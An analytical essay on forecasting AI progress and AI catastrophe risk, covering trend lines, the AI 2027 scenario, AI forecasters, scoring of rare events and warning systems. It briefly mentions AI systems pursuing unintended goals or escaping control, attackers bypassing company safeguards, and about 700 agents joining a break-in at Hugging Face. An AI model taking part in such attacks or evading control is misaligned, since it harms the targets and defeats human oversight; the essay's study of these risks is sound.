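Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, had similar trouble forecasting the 50% horizon. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she forecast 24, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100. GPT-6 Astra now has a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. Extending the five-hour record from November 2025 at a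 doubling every 131 days gives about 41. The task sets differ and the year isn't over, but so far that extrapolation is closer than either of her forecasts.

It would be unfair to conclude that extrapolating a trend line is more accurate than expert judgment, because someone had to choose the line. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time, 165 days, would have given about 26 hours, close to Cotra's January forecast, and it is easy to pick the faster line with hindsight. Still, hardly anyone has beaten the better of the two lines, and people who hedged between them did worse than that line. A service could use both lines as baselines from its first day, fixing them before each forecast, and find out within a year or two whether its forecasters can tell which one applies.

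Some of the largest surprises came where forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The researchers were forecasting an event of a kind that had never happened, as is anyone forecasting the first AI catastrophe.

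### Grading "AI 2027"

The forecast that people have graded most often is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It describes how AI might automate AI research and how governments and companies might react. Todd notes that its timetable was the project's single most likely path, which was earlier than the project's median forecast, so some slippage was to be expected.

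Progress was slower than the scenario predicted on some measures and faster on others. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, read the scenario's curve as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5, then the best model, had reached 25 minutes, and the record was still only 1.5 hours the following April. Another commenter found SWE-bench scores ten points behind the scenario. Revenue grew faster than predicted: the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

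Then in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that one important quantity, the speed-up in progress due to AI, was five months ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That forecast loses at least 4.6 points on the logarithmic score, compared with 1 point for a 50% forecast. But the 1.7-fold figure is also an estimate. METR's evaluators said that anything between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate would not surprise them, and at the lower end the scenario would not look slow.

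Naam draws the opposite conclusion from different data. By his calculation, the scenario's task lengths at 80% success are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google recorded on work inside their companies. He also finds that the gap is growing, because the task lengths OpenAI recorded internally increased much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. The scenario could be judged slightly behind schedule on benchmarks or wildly wrong on ordinary work, so a scored forecast would have had to name its measure in advance.

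Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasts of technical progress have held up and forecasts of politics and culture mostly have not. The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, AI agents, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. He also expected a large surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and chatbots that shifted people's political views, but has since said he was wrong about most of that. *AI 2027* similarly forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

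Nardo's explanation is that anyone willing to take an exponential chart seriously could forecast capabilities well, but charts can't be used to answer the questions that now matter, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo's evidence is a list of hits and misses picked from long essays that mostly gave no probabilities, so it is much weaker than a score. The AI Digest results show a similar pattern, though, with forecasters close on most of the benchmarks and about three times too high on public concern. This is a problem for a forecasting service because the harm AI agents do depends on attackers, companies and regulators as well as on what the agents can do. Incident forecasts are therefore at least partly the kind that forecasters have gotten wrong more often.

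### Forecasters that are themselves AI

A service would need thousands of forecasts a year, and AI systems could make them cheaply. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems forecast. Half of the score comes from questions that a program generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from questions on prediction markets and similar platforms.

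The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would do at least this badly against them 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead that the contest is too small to detect. Even so, the result came earlier than forecast. LEAP's superforecasters had predicted the previous winter that AI would beat their benchmark by 2028, while the experts had predicted 2030 and the public 2033.

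Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of professional superforecasters, had been objecting to claims of this kind for months. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), published before the July report, lists complaints from superforecasters on the LEAP panel. They said that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. They also said that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that because developers enter new systems every two weeks, one will eventually pass the mark by chance. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions settled so far lean towards the shortest lead times.

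After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) added that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas in practice they work in teams and revise. It also raised the possibility that models copy market prices, because the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but the institute concedes the point about the old baseline and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

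The copying objection, like the trend lines, raises the question of whether forecasters add anything to a baseline they already have. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August with the market price each had received. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the price and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So in this contest, a system that matches superforecasters is, like them, about as good as a price anyone can look up. AI incidents usually have no such price, and nobody knows how well either the system or the superforecasters would do without one.

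Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The ten best bots also did much better than all 274 bots combined, which trailed the professionals by 12 points. If a hub lets anyone enter a bot, a plain average of every entry may therefore forecast poorly. Wilson's comparison is the cleanest available, and it supports the institute's interpretation more than Good Judgment's.

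de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, and he credits speed: an AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top people on ordinary questions and asks how fast this advantage fades on other kinds. His first example is the conditional question, which asks how one event would change the chance of another. An AI risk service would have to answer many of those, and the contests so far say little about them.

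### Questions that do not resolve cleanly

AI Digest had to drop its question on OpenAI's persuasion rating because the company removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The median forecast had given a 40% chance that the rating would rise. With only four questions, the average Brier score would have been 0.283 if the rating had risen and 0.233 if it had not. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.25, so the removal left it unclear whether the forecasters did better than chance. A company that controls both a rating and the list of things it rates is a poor source for settling forecasts about itself. Where there is no alternative, the question should state in advance what happens if the category disappears, for instance that the last published rating stands.

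The wording of a question can also make forecasting scores misleading. OpenAI's "high" level for biological and similar risks had two alternative conditions: a model could enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many of the forecasters who gave a probability of about 30% and explained why argued that a truly novel threat was unlikely. They may well have been right, but the question resolved "yes" on the other condition. Questions about government action can have the opposite problem. Suppose forecasters are asked whether the United States will block the release of an AI model, and officials instead restrict one that is already on sale. The question resolves "no", so forecasters who expected intervention score worse than those who did not, even though they understood events better. A service can reduce such errors by asking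 several overlapping questions about the same development, so that scores depend less on the wording of any one question.

The third difficulty is that some questions have no source that could settle them. For AGI, LEAP relies on the judgment of its own members. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a date of 2050 if it happens.

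A vote gives the question an answer, which most AGI forecasts lack. But the forecasters belong to the panel that will vote, and by 2050 its membership will have changed, along with what people mean by "impressive". A forecaster therefore has to predict opinion as well as AI. The format can also make the forecasts confusing. In its first wave, the institute asked what share of panellists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert said 23% for the fastest. The institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected. A forecaster who is certain the share will be 23% gives the same answer as one who thinks 23% is only slightly more likely than any other share, and neither has stated a probability that can be given a Brier score.

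## Whether a good record on common events says anything about rare catastrophes

The third premise is that a good record on common events justifies some trust in forecasts of rare, severe ones. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. Each week, every model searches the web and submits new probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

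The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the four models at launch as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. They had the highest Epoch Capabilities Index scores among eligible models, with one model allowed per family. The headline forecast is the unweighted median of their answers. The median probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, it was 1.1% by 2030 and 8.5% by 2050.

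AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyber incidents and AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It forecasts these harms by severity level, and an event can reach a level through deaths, illness or economic damage. For example, 100,000 deaths and $220 billion of damage count as the same level.

All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may share mistakes. The ensemble will also change as better models appear. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If a new model with the same forecast as GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to about 7%, even if nothing in the world had changed.

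### Three meanings of "catastrophe"

Two panels of human experts have answered similar questions. The LEAP panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Researchers at MIT surveyed the other panel, of 272 experts, using the Delphi method, in which respondents answer in several rounds and see the group's views between rounds.

| Forecasters | What counts as a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 |
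|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models | AI causes an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population | 0.47% | 6% |
| LEAP's experts | AI causes the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start | 0.3% | 2% |
| MIT's Delphi panel | For example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of democratic norms | 10% or more for each of 18 risks | – |

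The first two definitions are nearly the same, so the models do give an AI catastrophe by 2050 about three times the probability that the experts do. The third is much looser. Ten per cent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, about 800 times the Delphi panel's threshold for deaths. The panel's threshold for damage is even easier to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites an FBI figure of nearly $21 billion for losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, so AI-assisted fraud could become "catastrophic" without any single dramatic event.

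MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of 24 risks reached the 10% level under "business as usual", meaning that nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, so its figures are projections. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. They also gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it did happen, would happen by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance by that year.

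The Delphi study's method of combining answers may explain part of this gap. According to MIT FutureTech, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the published figures are averages. If nine experts put two points on "catastrophic" and a tenth puts 82, the average is 10 but the median is 2. A reader who saw "10%" beside "0.47%" in a headline could not tell how the answers had been combined.

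### Why nobody can score the headline numbers

In another study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's answer as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several named abilities. Policy might well differ between these two levels of risk. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.3% and another always says 1.5%, and we start with no preference between them. Each year without an epidemic multiplies the odds in favour of the first by

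0.997 / 0.985 = 1.012

We would need about 190 years without an epidemic to reach odds of ten to one in favour of the first forecaster, since each such year multiplies the odds by about 1.0122, and 1.0122 raised to the power of 190 is about 10. The true risk would also have to stay constant throughout. An epidemic in the first year would favour the second forecaster by five to one, which is still short of ten to one.

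The headline forecasts of AI catastrophe are even harder to tell apart. If the world reaches the end of 2050 without one, the odds that LEAP's 2% forecast was better than AIRO's 6% will rise by a factor of only 0.98/0.94, or 1.04, so 24 years would give us almost no evidence about which was better.

AIRO makes one forecast that can soon be scored. Each model predicts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and on 10 September their median for 10 March 2027 was 176. If GPT-6 Astra's 169 was the record that day, the index's recent trend of seven points every six months also gives 176. The median forecast would then show no skill against the trend, whatever the actual score. The record had reached 174 by 9 November, so both predictions may be too low.

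### Did accurate forecasters agree about long-run risk?

If short-run skill carried over to long-run questions, the most accurate forecasters might agree more about the long run, or at least lean one way. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The questions ranged from test scores a few years away to human extinction by 2100.

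Of the 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test could have missed a weak link. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be significant, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller. But anyone relying on the third premise needs evidence for it, and this was the best place to look.

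On the AI questions alone, the forecasters who worried more about AI seem to have done better. For three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them only 9.7%. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5% for experts and 0.73% for superforecasters. However, experts did worse on carbon capture. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Perhaps experts expect more progress in the technology they study, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on carbon capture. Being right about how fast AI improves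 also doesn't show that someone is right about whether it will kill people.

The short-run record was itself unimpressive. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple prediction of either no change or a continued trend. The group's median forecast did better and may have beaten the no-change prediction, but it did not beat the trend.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore numbers like AIRO's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by past cases, a theory, or a personal judgement backed by a track record, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

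A forecaster who uses past cases needs a *reference class*, a set of similar events whose frequency is known. Car insurers have one, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which data they choose. For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to build reference classes anyway and got starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070, a range that rather supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The objection is weaker for smaller disasters such as epidemics, power cuts and break-ins, which have histories even if AI changes their frequency.

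Astronomers can use theory to work out how often large asteroid impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Physics, with some help from nuclear test data, shows how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI because the unknowns concern technology and politics.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes have to rely on judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. Among the tournament's AI experts, the most worried quarter put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more. Among superforecasters, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter were close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that longer discussion among 22 people who disagreed did not close the gap. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

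Scott Alexander defends such numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability expresses the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows, and that it is clearer than "unlikely", which could mean 25% or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object to using these numbers to justify costly policies, because a government owes the public reasons as well as a figure. AIRO could partly meet that demand by publishing each model's rationale with every forecast, though some of those rationales may be bad.

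Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot reveal a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always states it, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before the first forecaster could be expected to score better.

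But that calculation gives the two forecasters different events, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. Teams in a forecast hub answer the same questions, which cancels out most of that luck. On identical events, the forecasters' scores differ only where the true chance is below 1%, and about 100,000 forecasts would give the first forecaster a 95% chance of being ahead under either scoring method. Only about 1,000 of those would be for rare events, so a service that asked mainly about rare events would need roughly 1,000 forecasts. It would then find that events the second forecaster called 1% likely happened about half as often as forecast.

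A service has to score its rare events separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and knows nothing about the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score, about 0.10. An overall ranking would therefore rank the wrong forecaster higher if the goal is to predict rare harms.

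The statistics are less hopeless than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. If 230 comparable dangers had each passed without a disaster, that record would favor a forecaster who had put the chance of disaster at one in a million each time over one who had said 1%, by odds of ten to one. But this test needs a reference class, and nobody can name 230 dangers comparable to losing control of AI.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change everything are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that the logarithmic score adds to this, because its penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster will choose the top of their range. This overstates the effect, because under a proper score like this one the best forecast is the mean of the range. Someone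 who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should say about 1%, which is also the right number for weighing costs and benefits. The selection effect is a better argument, and a forecasting service would have to take it seriously when recruiting.

The risk could be large even if the estimates are in doubt. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, pointed out that uncertainty allows for a higher risk as well as a lower one, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves confidently stated that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their later proposal to separate out "speculative" risks and give them lower priority.

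Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasts of AI milestones from their criticism, because those events are not rare and a record on them is evidence of future skill. Their argument is therefore compatible with a service that forecasts test scores and everyday incidents. They object to using those forecasts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Three methods might narrow the gap between common events and catastrophes.

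### Climbing a ladder of severities

Seismologists estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from that of small ones. In most regions the number N of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or more follows

log₁₀ N = a − b × M

where a depends on how active the region is and b is usually close to 1. If b is 1, then a region with 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more should have ten of magnitude 5, one of magnitude 6, and a magnitude 7 about once a decade. A small error in b matters a great deal by the top of the ladder. With b at 0.9, the magnitude 7 comes every five years, and with b at 1.1, every 20.

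Earthquake forecasters also test their forecasts much as epidemic hubs do. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) describes how the field moved from arguing about whether earthquakes can be predicted to issuing probabilities and testing them. The main testing body is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability. According to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), its standard tests use only data gathered after a team submits its model, and the overwhelming majority of the earthquake counts are zero because most small areas have no earthquake on most days. Testers can still learn something by combining results from thousands of areas and days.

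Even for earthquakes, forecasts of the most extreme events are the least tested. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) notes that most evaluations do not explicitly constrain or extrapolate the tail of the distribution of earthquake counts, where earthquakes that trigger one another produce extreme numbers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to draw a harmful answer from a model, and extrapolates from the worst test queries to the worst that users will send. One experiment used 1,000 random test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries for each of 19 substances. The researchers could forecast whether especially bad queries would appear in use even when none had appeared in testing. A forecasting service could check such forecasts within weeks of a model's release. However, the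 method depends on users sending the same kinds of query as the testers, which an attacker searching for the worst query will not do.

History gives a rough baseline for catastrophes in general. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that catastrophes become rarer roughly in proportion to the share of people they kill, and that those killing 10% occur about once in 500 years. At that rate, the chance of one by the end of 2050 is a little under 5%. LEAP's experts gave 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause, and AIRO's models gave 8.5%. The true rate may be higher than the historical estimate, because old records probably miss some disasters.

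When we apply the same rule to AI alone, it gives a much lower chance of catastrophe than the experts do. LEAP's 62% by 2050 for the smaller event implies a rate of about 4% a year, and its 2% for a catastrophe implies about 0.08% a year, roughly 50 times lower. At AIRO's exchange rate between deaths and money, the smaller event's $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, and the catastrophe's tenth of humanity is about 18,000 times as many. If AI harm followed the historical rule, the experts' figure for the smaller event would imply a chance of catastrophe of about 0.005% by 2050, not 2%.

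The experts may be exaggerating, or they may expect the worst case to arrive by a different route, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that people can no longer control, rather than as a larger version of an ordinary accident. We can't settle this by extrapolating up the ladder from small events to large ones, because that works only if the same process produces both. The extrapolation would also be distorted because companies fix faults after small incidents, which makes larger ones less likely, and because thousands of copies of one model can fail together, which makes larger ones more likely. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 700 agents joined a single attack.

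Less severe events are still worth forecasting for their own sake. LEAP's experts expect the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. By 2031, they expect $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The FBI publishes the total every year, but it includes crime unrelated to AI, so a forecast could miss for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

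### Checking each step of a causal model

A second approach, which nuclear engineers have used since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, splits a disaster into steps. An *event tree* starts from a mishap, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and traces backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply and add the probabilities of the branches to estimate the chance of a meltdown that nobody has observed.

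*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to break a forecast of AI risk into parts. One builds scenarios from hazard to harm and estimates each step. The other uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it, so that a new test result or incident changes the probabilities of all the events that follow. Both let a service check the parts of a forecast even though it can't check the whole.

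Suppose a disaster needs four things to go wrong, and forecasters think the chance of each is either 10% or 90% but can't say which. The average chance for each is 50%, so the disaster has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If an experiment then shows that one of them has a 10% chance, the estimate falls to 1.25%, and if it shows a 90% chance, the estimate rises to 11.25%, which is nine times as high.

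The same chain shows why experts can differ widely without anyone being careless. In 11 of the 16 possible combinations the risk is below 1%, and nearly two thirds of the 6.25% average comes from the one combination in which all four steps are likely. Bates makes this point about out-of-control AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, giving a best estimate of a 1.6% risk of catastrophe but arguing that such averages mislead when the uncertainty in the steps covers several orders of magnitude. A service could publish the spread next to the average, though the average is still the right number for decisions that depend on expected losses.

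The biosecurity study checked one step in this way. The experts raised their estimate to 1.5% assuming AI had several abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, but when the researchers ran the comparison, they found that language models had already done it. So the service would have learned, several years earlier than expected, that one condition for the higher estimate held. It would not have learned whether passing the test helps anyone cause an epidemic.

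Causal models can go wrong by omitting a route to catastrophe or by treating steps as independent when they often depend on each other. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings. An omitted route can add more risk than all the listed ones combined. If a model puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that it omits a route carrying a 10% risk, the total is about 0.11%, and nearly all of it comes from the omission. Dependence between steps can also hide risk. The attackers skilled enough to get past an AI company's safeguards are probably also the most likely to succeed afterwards, so multiplying the average success rates for the two steps understates the risk. Bayesian networks can represent this dependence, but someone must estimate its strength,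 which experts find hard.

The third problem is that there is usually no data for the last step, estimating how bad the damage would be. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a partial substitute. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would project the cost of a disaster if one happened, but forecasters would still have to estimate its probability.

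### Forecasting what would change the forecast

The third approach uses early indicators. Forecasters say in advance how much their estimate of a distant catastrophe would change if some nearer event happened. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then rated the questions by *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change a forecast. An event that would change a forecast a lot scores low if it will almost certainly not happen.

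The questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. Another was whether AI systems in some country would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keep 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A service could use the method to choose which questions to forecast, since the most popular ones seem to be poor guides to the larger risk.

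Even the best question had only 6.3% of the highest possible value, so no single indicator would settle much. The ratings came from eight people, who made some of their estimates very quickly. They measure how much people think they would change their minds, not whether they would be right to. When questions resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues plan a first check of whether forecasters update as they said they would.

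That check is possible because conditional forecasts have to add up. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of catastrophe, thinks a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing, and would raise the 2% to 11% if it did. Then they must lower it to 1% if it doesn't, because

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

If a forecaster's rule is to change a 2% forecast when a warning sign fails to appear, keeping it at 2% breaks that rule. The forecasts of LEAP's experts pass a simple test of this kind of consistency. They gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if AI progress to 2030 is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid, and their overall figure of 2% lies between the two.

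AIRO will soon face a harder consistency test. In September, each of its models also forecast the risk on the assumption that the Epoch index in March 2027 would be at a level the model gave a one-in-four chance of exceeding. This raised the ensemble's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. If the index gets that high, the institute can ask the same four models again and see whether their estimates have risen by about that factor, allowing for other events in the meantime. It would have to keep the old models running, because newer ones will probably have replaced them in the ensemble by then. Consistent answers would make the models' reasoning easier to trust, but they would not test the accuracy of either probability.

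## Turning forecasts into warnings, and how people's reactions change the outcome

A forecast prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The fourth premise is that people can act on forecasts of AI risk, and that their reactions will not make the forecasts useless. Weather forecasters know a good deal about when a probability justifies action, but they have never had to allow for a forecast changing a storm's course.

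### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use the *cost-loss rule* to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. Let C be the cost of the precaution and L the loss it would prevent. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't will lose L if the event happens, which comes to p × L on average if its probability is p. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > C / L

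Suppose an AI company can spend $10 million on safeguards that would prevent a $500 million loss. On average, the safeguards are worth buying if the forecast probability of the loss is above 10/500, or 2%. At a forecast of 3%, they prevent an average of $15 million in losses, which is more than they cost. At 1%, they prevent only $5 million. If the safeguards would work only 60% of the time, the threshold would rise to 10/300, or 3.3%. These thresholds are based on average losses, so a company that would go bankrupt from a $500 million loss has reason to buy the safeguards at a lower forecast.

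Under this rule, a forecast can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right decision. LEAP's experts estimate a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and AIRO's models give 0.47%. Under either estimate, a precaution with a threshold of 0.01% is worth taking and one with a threshold of 5% is not. The difference between the estimates changes the decision only for precautions with thresholds between 0.3% and 0.47%.

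For catastrophes, C and L are usually the difficult terms. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the possible loss is large enough, this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution. The costs of acting too early are also easy to undercount, because nobody can list the innovations that a premature rule prevented.

Different users have different thresholds, so a single yes-or-no warning cannot suit them all. Suppose AI agents attack a hospital in 20 weeks out of 1,000. A service issues 40 warnings, of which 12 are right and 28 are false alarms, and it misses the other eight attacks. The table gives the hospital's total cost over the 1,000 weeks, in units of the loss from one attack:

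| Cost of a week's precaution (share of the loss) | Always take it | Never take it | Follow the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 20 | 8.2 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 12 |
| 30% | 300 | 20 | 20 |

Following the warnings is the cheapest policy for a hospital if its precaution costs between 0.8% and 30% of the loss from an attack. The upper limit is the share of warnings that were followed by an attack (12 of 40), and the lower limit is the share of weeks without a warning that had an attack (8 of 960). So warnings that are wrong 70% of the time can still help most users. Publishing a probability would help more users, because each hospital could choose its own threshold for acting.

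### Missed tornadoes and false alarms

The warnings in the example are about as good as US tornado warnings. The National Weather Service publishes three-day outlooks for severe weather and aims to issue a tornado watch at least two hours before the first tornado, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025). It issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025 (Graham 2026).

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, examined the warnings for the Commerce Department's inspector general. The service has a yearly goal for each of three measures:

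| Measure | Goal | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (average share of a tornado's track that a warning covered) | At least 72% | Below the goal every year since 2011 |
| Average lead time | At least 13 minutes | Below the goal every year since 2011 |
| False alarm ratio (share of warnings with no tornado) | At most 71% | Met the goal in 9 of 12 years |

*Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, lists several yearly detection rates between 57% and 64%. If the false alarm ratio in 2025 matched the 71% goal, about 2,100 of that year's warnings had no tornado.

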